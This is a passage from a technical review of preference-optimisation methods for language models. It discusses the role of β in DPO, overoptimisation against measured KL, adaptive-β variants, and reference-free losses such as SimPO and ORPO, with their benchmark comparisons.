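Among tokens that occurred at least 100 times, the end-of-sequence token lost the most probability, and it lost more at smaller values of β. This token ends the response, so a policy that avoids it keeps writing. With a β of 0.01, the Mistral policy's answers were on average 75% longer than the original model's. If the reference model gives the token a probability of 0.9 at the end of a complete answer, a fall of 2 nats in log-probability reduces this to 0.12, and the policy keeps writing 88% of the time. Yet 2 nats is a small part of the total change in a response of several hundred tokens.

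Liu and colleagues suggest that these extreme changes destabilise the model, which would partly explain its sensitivity to β. This is plausible, but they did not test whether limiting the changes prevents the collapse.

### Win rate against measured KL

Liu and colleagues varied β without measuring the KL divergence it produced. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) measured both KL divergence and win rate in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters for one epoch on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of β each. At several checkpoints they sampled summaries for 256 held-out prompts, measured the KL divergence from the reference model, and asked GPT-4 Turbo to compare the summaries with those in the dataset.

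For all three losses, the win rate rose with KL at first and then fell. The same pattern, called overoptimisation, was already familiar from RLHF. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had used one reward model as a stand-in for human judges and trained another on its labels. Optimising a policy too hard against the second model lowered its score from the first. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but its win rates fit the same formula:

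$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. The curve peaks where $\log d = a/b - 1$, and it returns to its starting value at about 7.4 times the KL of the peak. If the best policy were at 10 nats, the formula would predict that the whole gain had gone by 74 nats. Rafailov and colleagues found that this formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well. The data therefore support a rise and fall without singling out this formula.

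The smallest model moved furthest from its reference, had low win rates and started to decline almost immediately. The largest was less prone to overoptimisation, and with IPO it hardly declined. IPO also kept the KL lower, so its policies may not have moved far enough from the reference to start declining. A smaller check with Gemma-2-2B on Anthropic's dialogue data showed the same trade-off for DPO and SLiC.

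With a weak constraint, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs had their best win rate after a quarter of the epoch, or about 180 training steps, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 150. The win rate then fell as KL kept rising. So the best β depends on how long training lasts, and stopping early can partly replace a stronger constraint.

For DPO and SLiC, the loss and the accuracy of the implicit reward had little relation to the win rate. This weakens the evidence from the sweep by Liu and colleagues, because they selected checkpoints by validation loss. An earlier checkpoint might have scored better at a β of 0.005, for instance.

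Rafailov and colleagues also plotted win rates against the fall in the log-probability of preferred responses on held-out data. The win rate again rose before it fell, and a moderate loss of probability accompanied better summaries. Adding a length penalty changed the curve but did not remove the decline, so longer answers can't be the whole explanation.

A larger β doesn't necessarily keep probability on text in the training data. In a synthetic task, Rafailov and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on a single preference between two short sequences. All three losses moved substantial probability to sequences absent from the data. The trends were similar at β values of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, although the results were noisy.

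### Why β is not a pure KL control

*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) separates two effects of β that its usual description as a KL coefficient leaves out.

The value of β affects the size of each update because β is a factor in the DPO gradient. The derivative of the loss with respect to the gap $h$ between the two log-ratios is $-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$, which is $-\beta/2$ at the start of training. With plain gradient descent, making β ten times smaller therefore makes the first update ten times smaller, just as a lower learning rate would. If a finite optimum exists, a smaller β moves it further from the reference model but also makes the policy approach it more slowly.

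Kruzhilov tested this on Qwen3-4B-Instruct with HelpSteer3, a public set of preference pairs, using plain gradient descent with a fixed peak learning rate and five random seeds. Of the four values of β tested, 0.002 gave the highest final KL, at 0.83 nats per token. The final KL was lower, at 0.54, when β was 0.01, as the usual account would predict, but the policy barely moved at the smallest value, 0.0005. The initial gradient was proportional to β to within about 2%.

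A simple model explains the peak. Suppose that training on a pair effectively stops when the size of the derivative falls below a tolerance $\tau$. This tolerance stands for everything that limits a real run, including noise, the learning-rate schedule and the number of steps. The gap at which training stops is then

$$h^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\Big(\frac{\beta}{\tau}-1\Big), \qquad \beta > 2\tau.$$

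If β is at most $2\tau$, the derivative is too small from the start to move the policy away from the reference model. The gap is largest when β is about $4.6\tau$ and shrinks at larger values. Kruzhilov estimated $\tau$ at about 0.0006 in this experiment, so the policy should stay at the reference model when β is below about 0.0012 and move furthest from it when β is about 0.0028. These numbers apply only to that training set-up, and a higher learning rate would change them.

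Optimisers such as AdamW rescale small gradients, so they hide this effect until β is very small. This is why a small β can leave one model almost unchanged and make another degenerate. A value of β therefore means little without the optimiser and learning rate.

The other effect is on how much noise the loss assumes in the labels. Let $c$ be the coefficient on the KL penalty, and let $s$ be the scale of the judges' noise, so that they prefer the first response with probability $\sigma((r_w-r_l)/s)$. The DPO derivation replaces the reward difference with $c$ times the gap, which gives

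$$\sigma\Big(\frac{c\,h}{s}\Big), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \beta=\frac{c}{s}.$$

The usual formula sets the noise scale $s$ to 1. But a β of 0.1 could equally mean a penalty of 0.1 with a noise scale of 1, or a penalty of 1 with a noise scale of 10. The DPO loss is identical in both cases, so we can't tell from the data which one holds. With a smaller β, a given gap is weaker evidence of a preference. At a gap of 50 nats, the implied preference probability is 0.993 when β is 0.1 but only 0.62 when β is 0.01, so training at the smaller value keeps pushing the gap wider.

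Because the loss depends only on the product of β and $h$, it isn't comparable across values of β. A gap of 100 nats at a β of 0.01 gives the same loss as a gap of 50 nats at 0.02. Kruzhilov found two UltraFeedback runs with these values of β, and different learning rates, that had almost the same validation loss. But their KL divergences differed by a factor of about three, and their length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores by about 14 points. Choosing β by the lowest validation loss would therefore be a mistake.

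Kruzhilov's remedy is to divide the loss by β and subtract a constant:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1+e^{-\beta h}}{2}.$$

This loss has the same optimum as DPO, but its derivative at the start of training is −1/2 for every value of β, so β can be tuned separately from the learning rate. With plain gradient descent, the new loss and DPO produce the same updates if the learning rates are adjusted to match. The change therefore makes β easier to tune but doesn't improve the best policy available. All of Kruzhilov's runs trained small add-on weight matrices (LoRA) rather than the full model.

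### A different β for each batch

A single β may also be wrong because some preference pairs are more informative than others. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *β-DPO*, compared the original pairs in Anthropic's dialogue data with pairs whose rejected response came from a small SFT model and was usually much worse. On the original pairs, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model's win rate from 42% to 33%. On the pairs with SFT responses, a larger β helped.

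Their method therefore raises β for batches with large reward margins:

$$\beta_{\text{batch}} = \big[1+\alpha(\bar M-M_0)\big]\beta_0.$$

Here $\bar M$ is the batch's average margin, $M_0$ is a running average over earlier batches, and α sets how strongly β responds to the difference between them. If $\beta_0$ is 0.1, α is 0.5 and $\bar M$ is 0.4 above $M_0$, β becomes 0.12. The method also leaves out a fifth of each batch, mostly pairs with unusually large or small margins.

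For a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the win rate on the dialogue data rose from 51.5% with DPO to 55.2% when β changed batch by batch, and to 57.1% when the filter was added. Applying the same rule to individual pairs worked less well. When 40% of the pairs had an obviously worse response, DPO won 29.2% of comparisons, the batch version 34.9% and the pairwise version only 16.8%. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to outliers, whose unusual margins gave them extreme values of β.

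### A different β for each pair

Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) proposed ε-DPO in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*. The method adjusts β for each pair by testing whether a slightly weaker or stronger constraint would separate the two responses better. It does not use the size of the margin directly.

Training a separate policy for every β would be far too expensive, so ε-DPO estimates the neighbouring policies from the two models it already has. The formula for the optimal policy implies that changing β to $\beta/\lambda$ gives

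$$\pi^*_{\beta/\lambda}(y\mid x) \propto \pi^*_\beta(y\mid x)^{\lambda}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{1-\lambda}.$$

A λ slightly above 1 moves the policy further from the reference model, and a λ slightly below 1 moves it closer. The method applies this formula to one token at a time, which is an approximation, and treats the current policy as if it were already optimal. Each training step then works as follows:

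1. Compute the next-token scores of the policy and the reference model along both responses, as DPO already does.
2. Combine these scores to estimate the policies for $\beta/(1+\varepsilon)$ and $\beta/(1-\varepsilon)$.
3. If the preferred response's advantage in log-probability grows steadily as β falls, use $\beta/(1+\varepsilon)$ for the pair. If it grows steadily as β rises, use $\beta/(1-\varepsilon)$. Otherwise, keep β.
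4. Update the policy, and make the average of the chosen values the starting β for the next step.

For a small ε, the test in step 3 amounts to comparing $h$ with $K_w-K_l$, where $K_w$ and $K_l$ are the reverse KL divergences between the two models' next-token predictions, summed along the preferred and rejected responses. The method lowers β when $h$ is larger and raises it when $h$ is smaller. It therefore tends to lower β for pairs that the policy already separates well and raise it for pairs that the policy still separates poorly.

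This is usually the opposite of what β-DPO does. Lee and colleagues argue that a large margin doesn't reliably show that a pair is clear-cut. In one example with a margin of 88, the user asked about the singer Bessie Smith. The preferred response offered only links, while the rejected one at least attempted a biography, so the label may have been wrong. They also note that a larger β increases the gradient, so ε-DPO trains harder on confusing pairs. What they call a KL penalty is therefore partly a weight on each pair.

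Lee and colleagues tested the method on two chat models' responses to UltraFeedback prompts. The table compares it with DPO and SimPO, which has no reference model.

| Method | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard | Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral-7B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.3 | 32.6 | 26.8 | 16.3 |
| SimPO | 44.7 | 33.8 | 32.1 | 21.0 |
| ε-DPO | 46.4 | 36.7 | 35.6 | 17.2 |

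The AlpacaEval 2 scores are length-controlled. Without that adjustment, SimPO also led on Mistral, by 34.8 to 29.6. On Llama, β-DPO's length-controlled score was 43.4, between those of DPO and ε-DPO.

Lee and colleagues ran only their own method and copied the baseline scores from earlier papers, which can make comparisons unreliable. They and Wu and colleagues both followed SimPO's published settings for Mistral, but their DPO baselines were 26.8 and 21.0 respectively. This 5.8-point gap is larger than the 2.6 points that β-DPO gained over its own baseline.

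It is also unclear how much the pairwise adjustment contributed. With the chosen ε of 0.01, the values of β within a batch differ by at most about 2%. The shared starting value can change much more, because the adjustments accumulate. If every pair's adjustment were downward, the starting value would fall from 0.01 to 0.0037 in 100 steps. A fixed schedule for β might produce some of the same benefit, but Lee and colleagues didn't test one.

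Another experiment provides better evidence that the method helps. Lee and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B on Anthropic's dialogue data at four starting values of β from 0.01 to 0.5, and measured KL and win rate, using a separate model, PairRM, to judge the responses. The best ε-DPO policy beat the best DPO policy, so the advantage wasn't due to a badly chosen β for DPO.

### A weak constraint or none

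Setting β to zero in the ordinary DPO loss stops learning rather than removing the constraint, because the loss is then log 2 for every policy. Kruzhilov's rescaled loss has a meaningful limit of $-h/2$ as β approaches zero. In that limit, every pair has the same weight however far apart its responses are, so the reference model no longer affects the updates.

Kruzhilov trained a model with this limit, using AdamW. The model separated held-out pairs about as well as the best run with a positive β, but its training was less stable than any of the positive-β runs. The original DPO paper had also warned that removing the weight on each pair could make the model degenerate.

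For DPO, the evidence favours a weak constraint over none. The best β in the sweep by Liu and colleagues was five to ten times smaller than the usual 0.1, and Lee and colleagues used 0.01 because it had worked best for DPO on both models in the SimPO paper. But these values don't transfer to every dataset or reference model. Wu and colleagues needed a larger β for pairs with an obviously worse response, and Liu and colleagues found that the best value rose to 1.0 when they used a stronger, compatible reference model. A sound way to choose β is to compare sampled responses, and their KL from the reference model, at several points during training, since neither β nor the loss shows when a policy has moved too far.

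## Can preference training work without a reference model?

Several methods train on preference pairs with no reference model in the loss, and after careful tuning the best of them score about as well as DPO. They still need to limit how far the policy moves, usually by starting from a fine-tuned model and training briefly at a low learning rate. Some also keep the probability of the preferred responses from falling. When Liu and colleagues removed the reference model from the DPO loss without replacing it, the policy's answers were about twice as long as tuned DPO's and scored lower.

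### What the reference model costs

DPO has to run every pair through both the model being trained and the reference model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates that dropping the reference saves 70 to 140 GB for a model with 70 billion parameters, the size of its weights at one or two bytes each. This is a more modest saving as a share of total training memory, because training also stores gradients and optimiser state. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on eight H100 GPUs. Their reference-free method, simple preference optimisation (SimPO), took about 20% less time than DPO and used about 10% less memory per GPU.

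DPO can save the same memory. Its reference model never changes, so one can run it over the dataset once, store two log-probabilities per pair and unload it before training. UltraFeedback has roughly 61,000 pairs, so this takes about 122,000 numbers. Meng and colleagues acknowledge this option in a footnote and say that it was not standard practice. So when the pairs are fixed in advance, saving memory is a weak reason to drop the reference model.

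### A score that matches generation

A better argument is that DPO rewards a response for gaining probability relative to the reference model, but only the policy generates text after training. Meng and colleagues found that in almost half of the training pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly, the policy still gave the rejected response a higher average log-probability per token. SimPO uses that average as the reward, so the reward and log-probability rankings agree by construction.

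SimPO's reward matches generation only loosely, because ordinary sampling draws one token at a time and never compares finished responses by their average log-probability. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) says that SimPO's reward ranks responses in the same order as their likelihood at generation, but this is true only of likelihood per token. If one response has 100 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.6, and another has 50 tokens with an average of −0.8, SimPO gives the first a higher reward, although the policy is about 500 million times more likely to generate the second.

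### Three losses without a reference

SimPO scores a response by the policy's average log-probability per token,

$$a_\theta(y)=\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{|y|},$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response. The loss for one pair is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[a_\theta(y_w)-a_\theta(y_l)\big]-\gamma\Big),$$

where γ is a target margin. Meng and colleagues mostly set β between 2 and 2.5. This looks much larger than the values used for DPO, but SimPO divides it by the length of the response. In a 300-token response, a β of 2 gives each nat a weight of 0.0067, which is close to the values that work best for DPO.

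Length normalisation can replace part of what the reference model does, which is to correct for response length. Every extra token lowers a response's total log-probability, so without normalisation or a reference model, a long preferred response starts at a disadvantage and training has to inflate its probability to compensate. DPO removes much of this effect by subtracting the reference model's log-probability, which also falls with length.

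The target margin γ does not restrain the policy. The loss keeps falling after the margin passes γ, and a larger γ increases the weight on every pair. In IPO, by contrast, training narrows a gap that exceeds the target. Meng and colleagues found that raising γ improved the ranking of held-out pairs but lowered the likelihood of preferred responses. Win rates rose and then fell as γ increased.

Contrastive preference optimisation (CPO), which Xu and colleagues proposed in 2024 for machine translation, leaves out the normalisation and adds a likelihood term:

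$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\beta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x).$$

Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which Hong, Lee and Thorne proposed in the same year, also has a likelihood term, but compares the odds of the two responses. Let $p(y)$ be the exponential of the average log-probability per token, so that it always lies between 0 and 1. The loss is

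$$-\log p(y_w)-\lambda\log\sigma\Big(\log\frac{p(y_w)}{1-p(y_w)}-\log\frac{p(y_l)}{1-p(y_l)}\Big).$$

The first term of ORPO's loss is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the preferred response. ORPO's original purpose was to train a base model in a single stage, without separate SFT.

In the first section's worked example, the policy gave the two responses log-probabilities of −42 and −50, and the DPO loss stayed the same when both log-probabilities fell by 10. The next table applies the same test to the other losses, assuming the preferred response has 60 tokens and the rejected one has 50. The settings are β = 2 and γ = 1 for SimPO, β = 0.1 and λ = 1 for CPO, and λ = 1 for ORPO.

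| Loss | Log-probabilities −42 and −50 | Log-probabilities −52 and −60 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| CPO | 42.4 | 52.4 |
| ORPO | 1.16 | 1.33 |
| SimPO | 0.91 | 0.87 |

CPO and ORPO penalise the shared fall in probability, almost entirely through their likelihood terms. SimPO slightly rewards it here, because the preferred response is longer and so loses less log-probability per token. If the rejected response were longer, the SimPO loss would rise. SimPO's formula doesn't consistently penalise a shared fall, so any restraint on it has to come from how the training is run.

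### Low KL without a KL term

Meng and colleagues report that SimPO's KL divergence from the starting model was "reasonably small" although the loss contains no KL term. They attribute this to a small learning rate, a varied preference dataset and the tendency of large models to learn from new data without forgetting what they had already learned. They trained with SimPO for one epoch at learning rates of 0.0000003 to 0.000001, 20 to 67 times lower than in their SFT stage.

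Training can therefore be regularised even when the loss has no reference model, because a short run at a low learning rate can't move far from the starting model. Measured KL can also be low under such a loss, and it can be high under a loss that includes the reference model. Song and colleagues, for example, measured 45 and 69 nats for DPO policies.

Meng and colleagues measured the policy's KL divergence from the reference model on held-out preferred responses rather than on the policy's own text, so they could have missed a drift towards other kinds of text. They saw no collapse in well-tuned runs, but they warn that SimPO could in principle reach a low loss with a degenerate model.

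In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) added a scaling coefficient β to ORPO and measured KL using generated responses. When β was high, KL started near zero for methods with a reference model but not for ORPO. A high β in ORPO limits the size of the updates, but no term in the loss pulls the policy back to its starting point.

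### SimPO's results against DPO

Meng and colleagues compared the methods on two Mistral and two Llama 3 models. They made two of the starting models by fine-tuning base models on UltraChat, a set of example conversations, and used ready-made models from the developers for the other two. Each ready-made model generated its own training responses, and a reward model ranked them. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rates from 2024, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

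| Starting model | Before | DPO | ORPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on UltraChat | 8.4 | 15.1 | 14.7 | 21.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned on UltraChat | 6.2 | 18.2 | 12.2 | 22.0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 17.1 | 26.8 | 24.5 | 32.1 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 26.0 | 40.3 | 28.5 | 44.7 |

SimPO beat DPO in all four cases, by 3.8 to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and by 1.2 to 7.5 points on Arena-Hard. CPO scored below DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in every case. SimPO also has some support from real users on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous answers. After SimPO training, Gemma-2-9B-it rose there from 36th to 25th, and in September 2024 it ranked first among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. However, that result compares SimPO with the starting model, not with DPO.

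SimPO's advantage over DPO depended on length normalisation. Without it, the Mistral model fine-tuned on UltraChat scored 11.9, below DPO's 15.1. Without the target margin, it scored 16.8. SimPO both adds length normalisation and removes the reference model, so its lead does not show that removing the reference helped. A direct test would need DPO with length normalisation, which was not among the baselines.

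The β values tested for DPO may also have favoured SimPO. Meng and colleagues tried 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and the smallest worked best for both ready-made models, so an even smaller value might have done better. Data quality also affected the comparison. When a stronger reward model ranked the Llama-3-8B-Instruct responses, DPO and SimPO had the same raw win rate, 47.5%, although SimPO still led by 5.5 points after the adjustment for length.

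Neither DPO nor SimPO preserved mathematical ability. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's GSM8K score fell from 68.7 to 49.8 with DPO and to 50.7 with SimPO. CPO, which has a likelihood term, scored 67.4, and ORPO scored 64.6. On the data with better rankings, adding an SFT term to SimPO raised its score from 55.7 to 64.1. In these experiments, a likelihood term did more than the reference model to preserve mathematical ability, which the preference data hardly covered.

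### The plain loss and its entropy bonus

SimPO, CPO and ORPO all change more than the reference. Liu and colleagues isolated its effect by using $\beta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ as the reward, which leaves

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\beta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big).$$

This is CPO without the likelihood term. They show that it corresponds to a different reinforcement learning objective,

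$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]+\beta H(\pi),\qquad H(\pi)=-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log\pi(y\mid x)].$$

The entropy $H$ is high when the policy spreads its probability widely, so the objective rewards varied output. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the maximum-entropy setting. The link to the loss follows the same steps as the DPO derivation, but the best policy for one prompt is now

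$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}e^{r(x,y')/\beta}}.$$

DPO's optimal policy includes a factor of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Omitting it is equivalent to using a uniform reference model, which gives every response the same probability. With $N$ possible responses, the KL divergence from this reference is $\log N-H(\pi)$, so an entropy bonus is a KL penalty with a uniform reference. Gorbatovski and colleagues note that one can also view SimPO as using a uniform reference.

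A larger β therefore makes the policy more random. In the first section's two-response example, the common response had a probability of 0.9 under the reference model and a reward of 0, while the rare response had a probability of 0.1 and a reward of 1. The table shows the optimal probability of the rare response.

| β | KL penalty towards the reference | Entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9996 | 0.99995 |
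| 1 | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.52 |
| Infinite | 0.10 | 0.50 |

With two sensible responses, this difference is small. With real text, almost all possible strings are gibberish, and a uniform reference gives each of them as much probability as a good answer. The 24-token continuations in the experiments by Ziegler and colleagues have about $e^{260}$ possible forms. At a β of 0.1, a single good continuation would need a reward 26 higher than that of all the others to receive half the probability. In DPO, the reward doesn't have to make gibberish improbable, because the reference model already does.

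A real run never gets near this optimum. The text stays readable mostly because the policy starts as a fluent model and moves a limited distance, and the entropy bonus contributes far less. But the objective may favour long responses, because the entropy of a response adds up over its tokens and a policy can increase the bonus by writing more.

### What happened when only the reference changed

Liu and colleagues trained the same Mistral-7B SFT model on UltraFeedback with three versions of the reward: DPO's, one with no reference model, and one whose reference model did not see the prompt. They derived the third by scoring a response by how probable it makes the prompt, $\pi(x\mid y)$. By Bayes' theorem, this amounts to dividing $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ by the response's probability without any prompt, which they computed with the SFT model. They tuned β for each version.

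| Reward | Best β | AlpacaEval 2 score | Preferred response more probable | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 7.57 | 43.5% | 205.0 |
| DPO | 0.01 | 16.25 | 60.5% | 359.4 |
| No reference | 100 | 12.84 | 69.7% | 744.5 |
| Reference without the prompt | 0.01 | 13.63 | 60.2% | 389.3 |

The plain reference-free loss improved on the SFT model but scored 3.4 points below DPO, with answers about twice as long. SimPO without length normalisation scored 11.9 in an ablation from a similar starting model, which supports this result.

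The results in the ranking column weaken the argument from generation. The reference-free policy gave the preferred response the higher probability in 69.7% of held-out pairs, compared with 60.5% for DPO, but its answers were worse. A policy that ranks responses as the judges do therefore won't necessarily write good ones.

The end-of-sequence token may explain some of the extra length. On average across several values of β, DPO policies gave this token clearly different probabilities in preferred and rejected responses, while reference-free policies gave it more extreme probabilities overall but distinguished less between the two. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the reference stabilises the policy. Their third version is consistent with this, since even a reference that did not use the prompt kept answers to 389 tokens. That version scored only 0.8 points above the reference-free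 one, which is within sampling error.

The best β without a reference was 100, ten thousand times DPO's. Liu and colleagues suggest that the higher entropy from a large β helps prevent degeneration. A large β also means that a pair stops influencing training almost as soon as the policy ranks it correctly. At a β of 100, a log-probability gap of 0.05 nats between the preferred and rejected responses gives a margin of 5 and a weight below 0.01.

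Liu and colleagues also compared DPO with ORPO, using ORPO's score of 14.7 from the public AlpacaEval leaderboard. ORPO had looked better than DPO because it was usually compared with Zephyr, a DPO model trained with a β of 0.1, which scored 13.42. Their own DPO run at that setting scored 14.03, also below ORPO, but lowering β to 0.01 raised DPO's score to 16.25. The ranking therefore depends on the choice of β, and neither method's lead is large compared with the sampling error.

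The experiment shows that removing the reference model from DPO does harm. It did not include SimPO, which is designed to work without a reference model and had scored 21.5 in a similar setting, so we still don't know whether such a loss can match DPO.

### Comparisons under equal tuning

Gorbatovski and colleagues tested this by tuning eight preference losses, which took about 651 GPU-days. Each method started from the same SFT model and trained on the same fixed pairs. They tried at least six values of β for each method and usually four learning rates, but SimPO had only one learning rate on Llama 3.1 8B, so the tuning was not perfectly equal.

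They first tested ORPO with a separate SFT stage. On Llama 3.1 8B with UltraFeedback, the original one-stage version scored 14.8 on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2. Running SFT first and then training on ORPO's preference term alone raised this to 24.1, slightly above DPO's 23.4. DPO still led on Arena-Hard, 17.5 to 15.3, though the confidence intervals overlapped. When they kept the likelihood term in the second stage, ORPO scored only 13.4. The term that protected mathematical ability in the SimPO experiments thus came with a large loss in chat quality here.

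This two-stage ORPO has neither a reference model nor a separate likelihood term. Its preference term depends slightly on the absolute probability of the preferred response, but in the worked example above, a fall of 10 nats in both log-probabilities changes the term by only 0.003. The SFT starting point, the single epoch of training and the learning rate of 0.0000005 provided nearly all the restraint. In a separate test, tuning the new β improved ORPO by another 3.5 points.

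When every method was tuned, using a reference model made no consistent difference. On Reddit summaries, Llama 3.2 3B had win rates of 91.2% with DPO, 91.6% with SimPO and 90.2% with ORPO. In general chat, ORPO did best overall on Llama 3.1 8B, while on Mistral-7B SimPO led on Arena-Hard and IPO led on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2. Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that all the methods perform similarly to DPO or worse, which slightly understates how well the reference-free methods did. DPO's best β values on the two larger models were 0.003 and 0.005, both below the smallest value in the SimPO paper's search.

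Whether the loss was pairwise or pointwise mattered more than whether it used a reference model. Pairwise losses, such as DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO, depend on the difference between two responses' scores. Pointwise losses push the preferred response's score up and the rejected one's down separately. On Llama 3.1 8B, the four pairwise methods scored between 19.0 and 21.5 on Arena-Hard, and the four pointwise methods scored between 13.5 and 17.3. Both groups included methods with and without a reference model.

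Gorbatovski and colleagues used mathematics as a check that did not rely on a judge model. They trained two Qwen2.5 models on pairs of worked solutions and averaged their accuracy over six benchmarks.

| Model | SFT | DPO | IPO | ORPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | 30.2% | 30.0% | 29.7% | 28.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.0% | 32.8% | 32.3% | 32.8% | 31.5% |

ORPO matched DPO on the larger model, while SimPO was 1.3 points behind DPO on both models. Most of SimPO's gap on the larger model came from one benchmark, Minerva. All four methods also raised GSM8K accuracy well above the SFT level, so preference training, with or without a reference model, need not cause the drops that Meng and colleagues saw. The difference is most likely due to training on mathematical preference pairs.

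When the SFT stage used only 1% to 5% of UltraChat, or roughly 2,000 to 10,000 examples, DPO and IPO did better than the other methods, including SimPO and ORPO. Meng and colleagues had suggested that holding a policy close to a weak reference model may not help. In this test, a lightly fine-tuned reference model was still useful, at least with DPO's small β.

These comparisons cover fixed preference pairs and models of up to 14 billion parameters. Within those limits, they show that preference training can achieve good benchmark scores without a reference model. They provide less evidence about safety or unusual behaviour, which the benchmarks hardly test.

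### What recent training recipes do

The Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data and code, kept the reference model in both Tülu 3 (2024) and Olmo 3 (2025). Both recipes use a length-normalised form of DPO:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big).$$

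The SimPO paper's baselines don't include DPO with both length normalisation and a reference model. The Tülu 3 team chose this combination after it outscored SimPO in tests, which suggests that length normalisation is useful in its own right and also works with a reference model.

Several recipes for reasoning models drop the KL penalty in online reinforcement learning, including DAPO and Dr. GRPO, both from 2025, and the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3. These recipes train largely on problems where a program can check the answer. A learned reward model can become inaccurate as the policy moves away from its starting point, which is one of the main reasons for the penalty. That reason mostly disappears with a mathematics checker, which stays accurate however far the policy moves. The policy also trains on its own fresh responses, so if it drifts towards wrong answers, those answers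 earn low rewards and become less likely. DPO on stored pairs has neither safeguard, because its labels come from a judge's preferences and text outside the pairs can gain probability without ever being scored.

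## How can the reference model's probabilities mislead training?

If the reference model gives the rejected response a much higher probability than the preferred one, a DPO policy can have a positive margin while still giving the rejected response the higher probability. DPO then gives the pair less weight in training. Such pairs are common, but it is harder to show that they do harm, because a policy that ranks pairs badly can still write good answers.

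Suppose that the reference model gives the preferred response a log-probability of −60 and the rejected one −50. Several causes could produce these numbers:

- **A wrong ranking.** The responses are equally long and similar in style, but the rejected one contains a common mistake that the reference model finds likely.
- **Unfamiliar text.** Both responses have 50 tokens, but another model wrote the preferred one in a style that the reference model seldom uses. Its tokens average −1.2 nats each, and those of the rejected response −1.0.
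- **Length.** Every token averages −1.0 nats, but the preferred response has 60 tokens and the rejected one 50.

The DPO loss contains only the totals, so it treats all these cases alike.

### How well reference models rank pairs

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) measures the ranking accuracy of ten reference models, from GPT-2 to models with 7 billion parameters. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which a model gives the preferred response the higher probability. The table gives the range across the ten models, first for the probability of the whole response and then for the average log-probability per token.

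| Dataset | Whole response | Average per token |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's dialogue data | 45.5–46.7% | 49.5–52.9% |
| Stanford Human Preferences (Reddit comments) | 23.4–24.8% | 40.6–44.9% |
| AlpacaFarm (human votes) | 40.2–42.1% | 49.8–54.5% |
| Synthetic Instruct GPT-J Pairwise | 65.9–78.9% | 81.5–94.3% |

On the first three datasets, every model scored below the 50% expected from guessing when responses were compared by total log-probability, which suggests a systematic cause. Much of the shortfall comes from length, since preferred responses are usually longer and every extra token lowers the total. Averaging per token removes most of the shortfall but leaves the models close to 50%.

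Larger models were hardly better. On Anthropic's data, GPT-2 ranked 46.0% of the pairs correctly and Llama 2 7B ranked 46.3%. Fine-tuning on the preferred responses didn't help much either. Chen and colleagues find this unsurprising because such training gives the model no information about how the two responses compare.

Some of these apparent errors may be faults in the labels. In the Reddit data, for example, a comment counts as preferred if it was posted later than its rival but got more upvotes, which is a rough measure of quality.

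### The limit under perfect training

Perfect training would not correct every wrong ranking. If a fraction $p$ of judges prefer $y_w$, the best DPO or RLHF policy satisfies

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} + \frac{\text{logit}(p)}{\beta}.$$

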